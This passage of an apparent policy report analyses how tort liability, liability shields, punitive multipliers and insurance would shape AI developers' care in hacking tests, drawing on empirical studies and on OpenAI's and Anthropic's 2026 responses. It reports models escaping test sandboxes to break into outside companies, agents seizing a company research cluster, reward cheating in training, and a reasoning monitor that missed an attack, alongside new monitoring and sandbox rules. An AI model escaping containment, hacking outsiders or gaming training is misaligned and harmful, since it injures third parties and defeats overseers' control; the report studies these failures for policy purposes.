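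The earlier example of a test with a 4% chance of causing outsiders a $100 million loss shows how the rules work. Full care here means the $2 million sandbox, which cuts the chance to 0.5%. Token care, perhaps a quick look at the network settings, costs $300,000 and cuts the chance only to 3%. The last three columns show what the developer expects to pay, including the cost of care, under different rules.

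| $ million | Cost of care | Outsiders' expected loss | Total cost to society | Strict liability | Negligence | Shield lost only for gross negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Token care | 0.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Full care | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Full care is best for society, and a fully enforced negligence rule also makes it the developer's cheapest choice. A developer that takes only token care is negligent under that rule, because spending another $1.7 million would prevent $2.5 million of expected harm.

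The shield changes the result if courts do not consider token care grossly negligent. The developer then spends only $300,000, which is $1.7 million less than full care, but outsiders' expected losses rise by $2.5 million. The total cost to society rises from $2.5 million to $3.3 million. The developer would choose full care only if it expected courts to find token care grossly negligent more than 57% of the time.

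The choice between negligence and strict liability can affect whether the developer runs the test at all. If the test is worth $2.2 million to the developer, it will go ahead under negligence, because it pays only the $2 million cost of full care. Under strict liability it will cancel, because it must also pay for the remaining harm, which brings the total to $2.5 million. Cancelling is the better outcome if nobody else benefits from the test.

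### When victims recover only part of their losses

These results assume that victims recover everything they lose through carelessness. If they recover only a fraction r of expected losses, the developer's expected costs under negligence, in millions of dollars, become:

- no precaution: 4r
- token care: 0.3 + 3r
- full care: 2

Token care costs the developer less than full care once the share of expected losses that victims recover (r) falls below about 57%. Below 50%, full care is the most expensive of the three options, and below 30%, taking no precaution is the cheapest.

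Victims could realistically recover less than half of their losses. The break-in at the machine parts wholesaler caused $850,000 in losses, of which $390,000, or 46%, was likely to be recoverable. Some victims will also never sue. In an example from Shavell's survey, a $100 loss is certain unless the injurer spends $1 on a precaution, which cuts the probability to 1%. Suing would cost the victim $200, so nobody sues and the injurer takes no precaution. A credible threat to sue would have reduced the total expected cost from $100 to $4, including the cost of occasional lawsuits.

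Mistakes by courts can lead a developer to take too much care. If a judge might underestimate how careful the developer was, the developer may spend more than the law requires to leave a margin for error. But a developer will ignore a standard that is far too strict. If courts demanded a $5 million sandbox that added little protection, the developer would rather spend $2 million on precautions and pay for the occasional accident, for an expected total of $2.5 million.

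### Multiplying the damages

Suppose that victims recover only a fifth of expected losses because they trace only one break-in in five to the developer. Under negligence, the developer's expected cost is $0.8 million with no precaution, $0.9 million with token care and $2 million with full care, so it takes no precaution. Shavell's remedy is to divide the damages by the probability that the injurer will have to pay, which here means multiplying them by five:

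1 ÷ 1/5 = 5

If a victim identified the developer responsible for a $100 million loss, the developer would pay $500 million. Its average payment across all its break-ins, including those where it was not identified, would be $100 million. That equals the loss from each break-in, so taking full care would again be the developer's cheapest choice.

A smaller multiplier, m, can be enough under negligence because full care removes the liability altogether. The court only has to make token care cost more than $2 million:

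0.3 + (3 × 1/5 × m) > 2, so m > 2.83

Tripling the damages would therefore be enough here. Under strict liability, damages should be multiplied by five, because the developer would still run too many tests with a lower multiplier.

Polinsky and Shavell, in *Punitive Damages*, argue that courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if and only if an injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. California instead requires malice, oppression or fraud. If a developer took only token care in a test and the victims might never identify the developer, it would meet Polinsky and Shavell's condition but probably not California's. Calandrillo (2012) would drop the requirement of egregious behaviour and also objects to the Supreme Court's ceiling of about ten times compensation. Damages of five times the loss would fit under that ceiling, but if victims traced only one break-in in 20,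 the developer would have to pay 20 times the loss, and a court would probably find that award unconstitutional.

A developer partly controls its chance of escaping liability, because some victims, like the first two that Anthropic reached, learn of a break-in only if the developer tells them. A developer that reports its own break-in gives up most of that chance, so there is little economic reason to multiply its damages. A legislature could apply the multiplier only to break-ins that a developer failed to report. With a multiplier of exactly five, hiding and reporting would both cost $100 million on average, so the multiplier would have to be somewhat higher to make reporting cheaper.

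Multipliers do not help against a shield. If the law excuses token care, the developer owes five times nothing.

### Firms that cannot pay

A firm that cannot pay a damages award in full is judgment-proof and has less reason to be careful. Suppose a testing partner with $60 million in assets runs the test. It can lose at most $60 million, even if outsiders lose $100 million.

| Expected cost to the partner, $ million | Strict liability | Negligence |
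|---|---|---|
| No precaution | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Token care | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Full care | 2.3 | 2.0 |

The partner chooses token care under strict liability but full care under negligence, because full care removes its remaining liability only under negligence. Shavell finds that negligence keeps this advantage as long as the firm's assets are not too far below the possible harm. Here, the advantage disappears when the partner has less than about $57 million in assets.

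Sharing liability can weaken incentives in the same way. If strict liability makes a developer and its partner each pay half of the $100 million, and the developer decides on precautions alone, token care costs it less ($1.8 million) than full care ($2.25 million). Under negligence, a careless developer with a careful partner would bear the whole loss. A contract between them can correct the problem under strict liability, and so can a rule that makes a wealthy developer liable for its partner's mistakes, which gives the developer a reason to supervise its partner.

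A catastrophe can make even a large developer judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it owes. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets whose model could cause $200 billion in damage. A basic safety programme costing $10 million would cut the probability of that damage from 2% to 1%, an advanced one costing $50 million to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costing $200 million to 0.1%.

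The comprehensive programme is by far the best for society, with a total expected cost of $400 million against about $2 billion for the basic one. But the developer can lose only the $5 billion it has, so under strict liability its expected costs are $60 million with the basic programme, $75 million with the advanced one and $205 million with the comprehensive one. It therefore chooses the basic programme.

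Ramakrishnan argues that negligence liability gives the developer a significant reason to take extra precautions, because they may persuade a jury that it was careful. His figures support this for the advanced programme but not for the comprehensive one. The advanced programme costs less than $60 million and would remove the liability if a court accepted it as sufficient. If courts demanded the comprehensive programme, the developer would do better to choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy.

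He accepts that liability cannot adequately prevent harm on this scale, and warns that it could make matters worse. A developer that already expects to owe more than it can pay has little left to lose, so it may "gamble for resurrection" by racing ahead with risky work that could earn enough to save the company.

### What insurance could add

Compulsory insurance can make a firm with few assets take account of losses it could never pay itself. For example, if the insurer can observe how carefully the firm runs its tests, a fair premium under strict liability might be $4 million with no precautions and $500,000 with full care. If full care costs $2 million, the firm would spend that to save $3.5 million in premiums. But if the insurer cannot observe the firm's care, it charges the same premium either way, and a fully insured firm has no financial reason to be careful. Insurers reduce this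 problem, which economists call moral hazard, by inspecting firms, making them pay part of each loss, and refusing claims from those that break the policy's terms.

In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025), Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, examines when insurers' measures to reduce risk outweigh moral hazard. Trout finds them most promising for rare, large accidents that harm outsiders, such as a model copying itself to other servers during a test and committing major cybercrimes. Outsiders harmed by a test usually can't respond by taking their business elsewhere, as customers can when a product is unsafe.

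Trout also considers whether AI companies could pay $20 billion in damages, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover. Based on figures from mid-2025, which are now out of date, the largest technology companies could pay that much, but many start-ups could not. Trout still concludes that being "judgment-proof", or unable to pay damages, is not the industry's main problem, and doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash.

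Trout proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks only, ideally through a specialist insurer that the major developers jointly own. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary. The proposal would probably not have covered most of the 2026 break-ins, because Trout counts an accident as catastrophic only above $100 million.

A liability shield would make insurance less effective at encouraging care. If token care is enough to keep the shield, an insurer expects no claims from a developer that takes only token care, so it has no reason to offer a discount for full care or inspect the developer's sandbox.

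### Rivals and other people's benefits

Trout expects the race for market share to distort developers' decisions at least as much as limited assets do. Suppose full care delays a product, and a rival takes sales that would have earned the developer $1.5 million. Society loses little, because customers still get a product. But the lost sales raise the developer's cost of full care to $3.5 million, so it chooses token care at $3.3 million, even if courts enforce the negligence rule perfectly. Safety research has a similar problem, since the company that pays for it cannot easily stop competitors from using the results.

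Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that the developers most willing to go ahead may also be the ones that most underestimate the danger. Liability affects a company's decisions through its own estimate of the risk, so the most overconfident company has the least incentive to take precautions. For example, a company that wrongly puts the risk of the unprotected test at 1% expects to pay only $1 million if it takes no precaution. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore want regulators to require some precautions regardless of how safe a company thinks its model is.

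Some tests help people who do not pay for them, for instance by showing other companies which attacks to prepare for. Suppose the test worth $2.2 million to the developer is also worth $1 million to outsiders. The total benefit of $3.2 million exceeds the cost of $2.5 million, so the test should go ahead. The developer runs it under negligence but cancels it under strict liability.

Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues for combining strict liability with subsidies. A $1 million grant would make the test worthwhile again. Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability for advanced AI, has made a similar proposal. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from removing useful abilities that might lead to claims, and that legislators are unlikely to create a subsidy precise enough to prevent this. His objection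 is weaker for evaluations, because a government can pay for a particular test more easily than for every beneficial use of a model.

Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether negligence law can control an activity itself. Weil points to harm that no known precaution would have prevented. Ramakrishnan replies that going ahead can itself be careless. He cites *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball flew out of a ground and hit a woman. Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there.

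A claim that OpenAI should not have restarted its tests on 7 July would follow Lord Reid's reasoning. Negligence law can deal with a single decision like this one, but a jury would find it much harder to say that a developer should have run 400 tests instead of 500. Shavell's argument for strict liability is more persuasive for decisions about how many tests to run.

### When it pays not to look

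Ramakrishnan argues that liability can also discourage developers from investigating their own risks. An investigation may produce evidence that a model caused harm, and that managers knew about a danger before they went ahead. Victims can use this evidence to win compensation and possibly punitive damages. He finds this especially disturbing in AI because AI companies have so much of the expertise needed to understand the risks.

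Suppose a developer suspects that an old test broke into a company's systems and caused a $100 million loss, and the victim has a one-in-five chance of tracing the loss to the developer. If the developer does nothing, its expected liability is $20 million. If it searches its records, finds the break-in and tells the victim, it may have to pay the full $100 million. Searching and telling the victim could therefore add $80 million to its expected liability, even though the victim and other companies would benefit from knowing what happened.

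In 2024, van der Merwe and colleagues, including Ramakrishnan, suggested strict liability as one possible remedy. Victims would no longer need to prove carelessness, so developers would have less reason to avoid creating evidence of it. Ramakrishnan now considers this a partial remedy at most, because evidence of bad conduct would still increase punitive damages. Strict liability could also make proof of causation more damaging to developers, since a victim who had it would need to prove little else. A developer that kept few logs would be harder to connect to a break-in, and under strict liability it would not have to worry about a jury finding its poor record-keeping careless.

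In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about documentation. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers confirmed that good records of how a company manages risk can significantly reduce its liability. They also warn about a lack of real scrutiny, pointing to research that found "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts in Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster.

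Both arguments can be right, because the value of a record depends on what the developer does next. A report that identifies a weak sandbox helps a developer that then spends $2 million to fix it, but is very damaging to one that reads the report and runs the test anyway. However, a developer must decide whether to investigate before it knows how much a fix will cost.

Van der Merwe and colleagues also suggest that legislators could require companies to investigate and document risks, or make doing so count as evidence of care. That evidence should not be a complete defence, because a developer could then commission a thorough report and ignore it.

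Ramakrishnan would also let a jury infer carelessness when a model does something that would be a serious crime or intentional tort if a person did it. A developer without records would then struggle to show that it had been careful, so developers would have a reason to document their precautions. The rule would not help a victim who never discovers which company's model caused the harm.

For those cases, he suggests that legislators consider extra damages against developers that fail to discover or disclose harm they have caused, or fail to hire independent investigators. After a catastrophe, officers and directors could be personally liable if their company had not hired such investigators. He doubts these measures would be enough, because even ordinary compensation gives a company some reason to avoid finding out what harm it has done. He therefore wants the law to require investigations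 in advance and to give independent experts the power to check them.

### How the exceptions change the incentives

A liability shield's exceptions, which specify the conduct that removes it, affect both how much a developer spends on care and whether it looks for dangers. The table applies four possible exceptions to the $100 million example, assuming that the shield otherwise blocks victims' claims completely and that courts apply each exception accurately.

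| What removes the shield | Cheapest choice for the developer | Effect on investigating risks |
|---|---|---|
| Gross negligence | Token care | Rewards enough checking to avoid the label |
| Recklessness | No precaution if the danger is neither known nor obvious, otherwise token care | Discourages looking, because a discovery can create a duty to act |
| Willful misconduct | No precaution | Makes looking safer, but gives little reason to act on the results |
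| Failure to investigate or report | No precaution beyond what the exception requires | Rewards looking and reporting |

An exception for gross negligence works best if courts don't accept token care as enough to avoid it. In California, a quick check might count as "scant care" and so avoid a finding of gross negligence, though a jury could still reach that finding if it saw an extreme departure from ordinary care. In New York, a developer that honestly believed its machines were offline might keep its protection from liability without making even a quick check.

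Under an exception for recklessness, learning about the 4% risk would cost the developer at least the $300,000 for token care, so it would be better off not finding out, unless the danger was so obvious that ignorance would not protect it. An exception for willful misconduct removes this incentive to stay ignorant, because knowing about a 4% risk is very different from knowing that harm is probable. But it would also let the developer read the warning, do nothing and keep its protection.

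All of these shields also lead developers to run too many tests. A developer that takes token care and is not liable for the remaining harm will run any test worth more than $300,000 to it, even though each test costs society $3.3 million. Compulsory insurance would not correct this, because insurers would have no claims on which to base premiums.

Withdrawing the shield from developers that fail to investigate or report would produce more information but not necessarily safer tests. If the shield blocked only regulatory penalties and victims could still sue for ordinary negligence, full care would remain the developer's cheapest choice as long as victims recovered more than about 57% of expected losses. The developer would still have some reason to hide a break-in, since reporting it would help the victim sue. Higher damages for unreported break-ins could offset that incentive if the developer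 had enough money or insurance to pay them.

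## Does liability make companies more careful in practice?

Economic models predict that companies take less care when the people they harm can recover less from them. Researchers have tested this prediction in hospitals, aviation and the chemical industry, mostly by comparing what happened before and after a change in the law. Nobody appears to have published a similar study of AI developers, so the evidence on them comes from what OpenAI and Anthropic did before and after the incidents of 2026.

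### Damage caps and hospital safety

Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas limited what malpractice victims could receive for pain and other non-economic harm, according to Jotwell, a website where law professors review new scholarship. If the threat of damages keeps hospitals careful, patients in these states should have become less safe.

*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) measured preventable harm with standard indicators, such as surgical tools left inside patients and infections from catheters. It compared the change in the five states with new caps on damages to the change in states without them, and found that preventable harm became more common where the caps applied. Injuries rose but deaths did not, according to Relias Media, a publisher for hospital managers.

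This is the best evidence that potential defendants respond to how much they might owe. Careless defendants were still liable under the caps, and victims could still claim their medical bills and lost wages. The study's main weakness is that its indicators come from records that hospitals compile largely for billing, so a change in record-keeping could look like a change in safety.

Frakes and Jena (2014), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found a much weaker effect. They used hospital discharge surveys from 1979 to 2005 and health surveys from 1987 to 2008, and estimated that malpractice liability improves the quality of care modestly at most. They suggest this is because courts mostly judge doctors by the customs of their own profession, so a doctor who does what colleagues do faces little risk of liability, however large the awards are. Doctors seemed to respond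 more when the law changed the standard of care itself.

If the same is true of AI, a rule that requires developers to verify a sandbox before each test may achieve more than higher damages. But a court can already find an entire industry careless, as one did in a 1932 case against a tugboat owner whose boats lacked working radios. AI developers therefore cannot rely on custom as safely as doctors can.

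Research on road accidents has not settled the question either. According to Jotwell, nearly a dozen studies have tried to measure whether tort law deters dangerous driving, with mixed results.

### Doctors whom patients cannot sue

Fear of lawsuits can also lead people to take precautions that achieve little. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes a study by the economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber, who examined the records of nearly 12 million people in the US military's health system from 2003 to 2013. Active-duty personnel could sue over treatment at a civilian hospital, but not over treatment by military doctors on a base. Their families could sue over their own treatment in either place.

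Frakes and Gruber compared these groups. They also studied closures of military base hospitals, which moved many active-duty patients to places where they could sue. Patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care and 22% less diagnostic testing. Their health was not measurably worse, although Frakes and Gruber did not consider this conclusive. They also cautioned that military doctors are more likely than other doctors to be salaried, and that soldiers are healthier than most patients.

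The risk of being sued does not always lead doctors to do more. In *Defensive Medicine and Obstetric Practices*, again using military data, Frakes found suggestive evidence that doctors performed more caesareans when patients could not sue.

Liability may not make AI developers run more hacking tests, despite the 22% figure. A scan helps protect a doctor against a claim for a missed diagnosis and rarely harms a stranger. A hacking test may help protect a developer against claims over the released model, but the test can itself harm a stranger who then sues. Developers that respond as the military doctors did would run more of the tests that lower their legal risk and fewer of those that raise it.

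### Planes more than 18 years old

In 1994 Congress exempted the makers of small aircraft from most product liability claims once a plane was 18 years old. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) used this law to study how owners and pilots behave when they can no longer sue the manufacturer. The manufacturer had designed and built each plane many years earlier, so the care it took could not change when the plane turned 18.

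They followed 20,000 aircraft between 1982 and 2003. When a plane lost its protection, its chance of an accident in a given year fell by 0.084 percentage points from a base of 0.74%:

0.084 ÷ 0.74 ≈ 11%

Tabarrok later wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013) that the published version put the drop in accidents at 13.6%. Owners kept about 5% fewer of the exempt planes in active use, and night flying, which is more dangerous, fell by 67% from a low starting point. When Helland and Tabarrok reran the analysis as if Congress had passed the law in 1987, they found no such drop in accidents. Comparing only planes aged 17 and 19 gave a similar decline, but it was not statistically significant.

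This study shows that potential victims take more care when they will have to bear the loss themselves. It does not prove that liability makes products more dangerous. Because its design holds manufacturers' care constant, it cannot show whether manufacturers build less safely when the law protects them.

Unlike a pilot, who can decide not to fly an old plane at night, Hugging Face had no say in whether OpenAI ran its test. Hugging Face could have fixed its flaws sooner, but it already had a strong reason to, because criminals attack companies like it all the time. Shielding AI developers from liability would therefore probably not make potential victims much more careful.

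The aviation law also affected how many planes companies built. Helland and Tabarrok note that Cessna had stopped making small planes because of liability and resumed soon after the law passed. This fits Shavell's distinction between how carefully people do something risky and how much of it they do.

In *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, Nelson and Drews (2008) argue that liability made flying more dangerous by discouraging sales of new planes. Manufacturers' liability costs rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and sales of new aircraft fell by 90%. Pilots kept flying older planes, which Nelson and Drews estimate raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Some bought home-built planes, which crash more often. A recession and high interest rates also hurt sales in the early 1980s, so liability may not explain the whole fall.

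The equivalent danger in AI is that a developer skips an expensive test and releases the model anyway, which would be worse for the public than a somewhat risky test. A law that makes developers liable only for accidents during testing would encourage them to skip tests. Making them liable for harm after release as well would give them a reason to keep testing.

### Moving hazardous work into small companies

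A large company can also respond to liability by leaving dangerous work to a firm with few assets. In *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) studied the entry of small firms into American industries between 1967 and 1980, focusing on workplace hazards that cause disease years after exposure. By the time workers fall ill, a small company may have closed or be unable to pay.

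After liability rules changed in the early 1970s, small corporations entered risky industries at a substantially different rate. Ringleb and Wiggins see this as a sign that larger companies were shedding hazardous work. But the study counts new small firms without observing why people founded them, and some may have had nothing to do with liability.

Alberini and Austin (1999) describe an example in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*. In 1973 Allied Chemical subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small company owned and run by two former Allied employees. Kepone dust covered the factory floor, and both companies illegally discharged the chemical into the James River in Virginia. The government fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, but the company was worth only $32 and never paid. A federal judge fined Allied $13.2 million for its own pollution.

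Alberini and Austin also studied toxic spills across the United States from 1987 to 1995, when the number of states imposing strict liability for cleaning up hazardous sites rose from 27 to 40. States with serious spills were more likely to adopt strict liability, so a simple comparison did not show that it helped. After adjusting for this, Alberini and Austin found that strict liability made spills less severe. They also found signs that companies were passing riskier production to smaller firms. The result depends heavily on the adjustment, and state totals don't show what individual companies decided.

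There is no sign that Anthropic hired Irregular to avoid liability. Anthropic says that outside partners provide independent assessments and a wider range of tests than it could build alone. It could also still face claims for its own carelessness, such as failing to check the internet connection. The chemical industry's experience is more useful as a warning to legislators that imposing strict liability only on the company that operates a test would give a developer a stronger reason to let a small partner operate it.

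### Telling victims what happened

In the 2000s, most US states adopted laws that require companies to notify people when their personal data is stolen. In *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (2011), Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti compared states before and after they adopted these laws, using reports of identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission from 2002 to 2009. They estimated that the laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by 6.1% on average.

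This figure is uncertain because many victims never report identity theft or learn how the thief got their details. The study also cannot fully separate the effect of companies improving their security from the effect of customers cancelling their cards after a warning. But both effects are useful for AI policy. A company that learns that a model has stolen its passwords can change them, whether or not it sues.

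### Is there any evidence on gross negligence?

Three of the states in Zabinski and Black's study provide the best test of a gross negligence standard. Texas in 2003, and Georgia and South Carolina in 2005, made it much harder to sue over emergency care by requiring patients to prove roughly gross negligence. *The Effect of Malpractice Reform on Emergency Department Care* (2014), by Daniel Waxman and colleagues, examined about 3.8 million emergency visits by Medicare patients at 1,166 hospitals between 1997 and 2011.

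Waxman and colleagues found no reduction in advanced scans or hospital admissions in any of the three states after the law protected emergency doctors. Charges per visit fell only in Georgia, by 3.6%. If doctors had been ordering scans mainly to protect themselves, they should have ordered fewer after the change. They may not have trusted the new protection, or they may have ordered the scans for reasons unrelated to lawsuits.

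The study measured how much care doctors gave, not how many patients they injured, so it cannot show whether the protection made them careless. The rise in preventable harm that Zabinski and Black found does not settle this either, because the three states that adopted the protection also introduced damage caps at about the same time. The evidence on gross negligence standards is thin, and none of it concerns companies that test new technology. The prediction that such a standard would lead a developer to take only token precautions therefore depends on theory.

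### How closely do these settings resemble AI testing?

The most important differences are whether victims deal regularly with the defendant, since those who do can avoid it or negotiate with it, and whether victims know who harmed them, since those who do are more likely to sue.

| Setting | Change in the law | Who suffers the harm | Do victims know who caused it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | States capped damages | The hospital's patients | Usually |
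| Military medicine | Some patients cannot sue | The doctor's patients | Usually |
| Small aircraft | Manufacturers became exempt after 18 years | Mostly people who chose to fly | Usually |
| Hazardous chemicals | Liability became stricter | Workers and neighbours | Often not for years |
| Data breaches | Companies had to notify victims | Mostly customers | Rarely without a notice |
| AI hacking tests | California removed one defence in 2026 | Strangers | Rarely, unless the developer tells them |

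Chemical spills and data breaches resemble AI tests most closely, but the studies of hospitals have better data. A doctor's insurer usually pays malpractice claims, and premiums often depend more on the doctor's speciality than on individual mistakes. A large AI developer might have to pay much of a claim itself, so it could respond more strongly to liability than a doctor would. But a developer may run hundreds of thousands of tests before one leads to a lawsuit, so it may have fewer claims to learn from than a hospital, which treats thousands of patients and faces claims frequently.

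### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI began to separate risky workloads more thoroughly from the internet and from its other systems. When a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during training or evaluation, OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. If there is a severe alert, responders must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. Under that rule, the staff who investigated the 27 June alert could not have let the run continue just because they were unsure how serious the alert was.

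These precautions take substantial computing power and delay research. Techzine, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI has assigned 20% of its computing power for training and evaluation to monitoring. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding it for completing tasks) for two weeks on the models it was preparing to release. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold afterward. OpenAI acknowledges "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

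Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day it began its review. It resumed them after adding a filter that blocks attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company also sets out rules for partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards:

- Hacking tests run without internet access by default, and someone verifies this before every evaluation.
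- Partners first ask the model to try to escape from the sandbox, under close supervision and without an internet connection.
- The prompt tells the model which systems it may attack, and says "You should not access the internet" instead of claiming that there is no access.
- A monitor follows each run as it happens and ends it if the model goes outside its permitted scope.

On 9 October Anthropic suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations, after reporting that its models had taken unintended actions on real websites.

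Spending more on precautions does not guarantee that they will work. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the earlier incidents and found that the ones that block actions in real time reliably caught the behaviour. Monitors that review the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the malicious PyPI package, because that reasoning led the monitor to classify the internet as simulated.

### Changes, investigations and lawsuits in order

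Government pressure on OpenAI grew while it was making these changes. Alabama's attorney general investigated whether its safety controls had violated consumer protection law (Kanchwala, *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*). Members of a Senate subcommittee then wrote to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asking about the breach (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*).

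| 2026 | What the companies did | Investigations and lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic reversed three days of training after signs of cheating, froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy | None over these incidents, which were not yet public |
| July | OpenAI blocked outbound traffic from the affected research workloads. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests. Both disclosed break-ins | No lawsuit yet |
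| August | OpenAI paused some training, expanded monitoring and published its technical report. Anthropic set rules for partners and resumed outside testing | Fifteen attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve evidence, and Alabama issued a subpoena |
| September | Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident and agreed to an independent investigation by METR | Senators wrote to OpenAI, LASST sued it and California issued a subpoena |
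| October | Anthropic suspended live internet access in internal evaluations | The Federal Trade Commission confirmed subpoenas to both companies |
| November | OpenAI said it had cooperated with California's investigation | Four advocacy groups sued five developers, and California sued OpenAI |

The companies made most of these changes before anyone sued. OpenAI had cut off outbound traffic and Anthropic had written its rules for partners before LASST filed its complaint on 29 September. But liability can influence a company before a lawsuit begins. Any competent lawyer would have warned OpenAI on 20 July that Hugging Face might sue.

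### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

*FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* (Washenko, 2026) reported on 15 October that the FTC was investigating both companies over possible harm to consumers. The inquiry had begun in the summer, according to *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, October 2026). The agency reportedly asked for documents on incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

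The FTC enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. Harm to Hugging Face's customers may fit this definition more easily than harm to an unrelated company whose server a model attacked. For a deception claim, the agency would examine whether the developers misled people about their safeguards or testing.

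The agency generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of this ban. It usually seeks an order that requires better safeguards and regular outside assessments, often for 20 years. Breaking the order can cost more than $50,000 per violation. Because such an order could affect how a developer runs every later test, it may matter more to the company than paying for one hacked server.

A deception case could also lead developers to publish vaguer descriptions of their safeguards. The public would then know less about their tests and be no safer.

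Anthropic has warned that the FTC's AI safety inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, October 2026). The warning shows that Anthropic takes legal exposure seriously, but companies have good reason to tell investors about every substantial risk. It does not show that the inquiry had already changed any test.

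### Did liability cause the changes?

California negligence law and AB 316 already applied to Anthropic's tests before the incidents, yet neither Anthropic nor Irregular made the simple check that would have revealed the open internet connection. Liability may have made developers more careful in other decisions, but it did not lead either company to make this check.

The incidents show that a general duty of care may have little effect on people who do not think their test could hurt anyone. They cannot show how often liability made developers more careful, because nobody reports a break-in that a precaution prevented. Developers may have sealed many tests properly, or cancelled them on a lawyer's advice.

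In April, before it knew about any of the break-ins, Anthropic began a company-wide effort to improve its security. It reduced the number of accounts with access to model weights and customer data, and set its own computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default. Anthropic concedes that this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

This is roughly what Shavell's model would predict. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to protect its own models and customers, but outsiders would bear most of the harm if a partner's test machine was open to the internet. A simpler explanation is also possible: Irregular operated the machines, so Anthropic's security staff may never have looked at them. Greater liability would help under either explanation if it gave Anthropic a reason to inspect its partner's work.

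Some changes at OpenAI had other causes. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that early results for Astra, a newer model not involved in the attack, were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out its "Critical" level of capability. OpenAI therefore paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It would have needed better sandboxes for such a model even without the attack. OpenAI also says many of the training methods it now uses more widely were in development well before the incident.

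OpenAI also had reason to contain its models for its own protection, regardless of what it owed third parties. Between 13 and 19 July, its agents attacked the company's own network and gained full control of a research cluster.

AISI stopped its tests promptly in July, even though it has no customers to lose and may be immune from suit. Evidently, an organisation does not need to fear damages to stop a test that it can see going wrong. Liability could matter more for slower, less visible decisions, such as whether to pay for monitoring that will probably find nothing.

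The effects of liability and reputation are hard to separate because the same event can expose a company to lawsuits and damage its reputation. OpenAI says it contributed to Hugging Face's investigation and added Hugging Face to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. This may have helped to avoid a lawsuit, but a company that wanted to keep a business partner would have done much the same.

Neither company gives fear of lawsuits as a reason for its changes. This is weak evidence that the fear played no part, because opponents could quote such an admission against the company. Internal messages from July and August would be much better evidence, and some may eventually become public through the lawsuits.

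### Has legal exposure made the companies say less?

Both companies kept publishing damaging information after it became clear that someone might sue. OpenAI wrote in its blog post of 26 August that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Its technical report, published the same day, uses the more cautious "could have". The difference matters to a claimant because "should" comes much closer to admitting carelessness.

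Anthropic disclosed its fourth incident in September and the milder cases on 9 October, ten days after LASST sued OpenAI. It also promised to publish regularly on how its models behave, with clear criteria for what it will report. These decisions do not support the idea that one prominent lawsuit is enough to stop AI companies from disclosing incidents. But Anthropic was not the defendant, and a company already under scrutiny may find it safer to disclose incidents itself than to have someone else reveal them.

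Publicity had a clearer effect than any lawsuit. Anthropic says it began searching its records because OpenAI had disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. If a liability rule had discouraged OpenAI from publishing, the companies that Claude had hacked might still not know.

By contrast, California alleges that OpenAI gave investigators little beyond public information. A company may willingly publish its own account of an accident but resist requests for the underlying records, and a count of its blog posts would not show that kind of caution.

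No survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked AI companies whether legal exposure led them to cancel tests, delay reports or keep fewer records. Even a good survey would depend on answers from companies that might benefit from claiming that liability discourages safety work. Researchers could learn more by comparing how developers run the same kinds of tests before and after a state changes its liability rules. They would need access to records of cancelled tests as well as completed ones.

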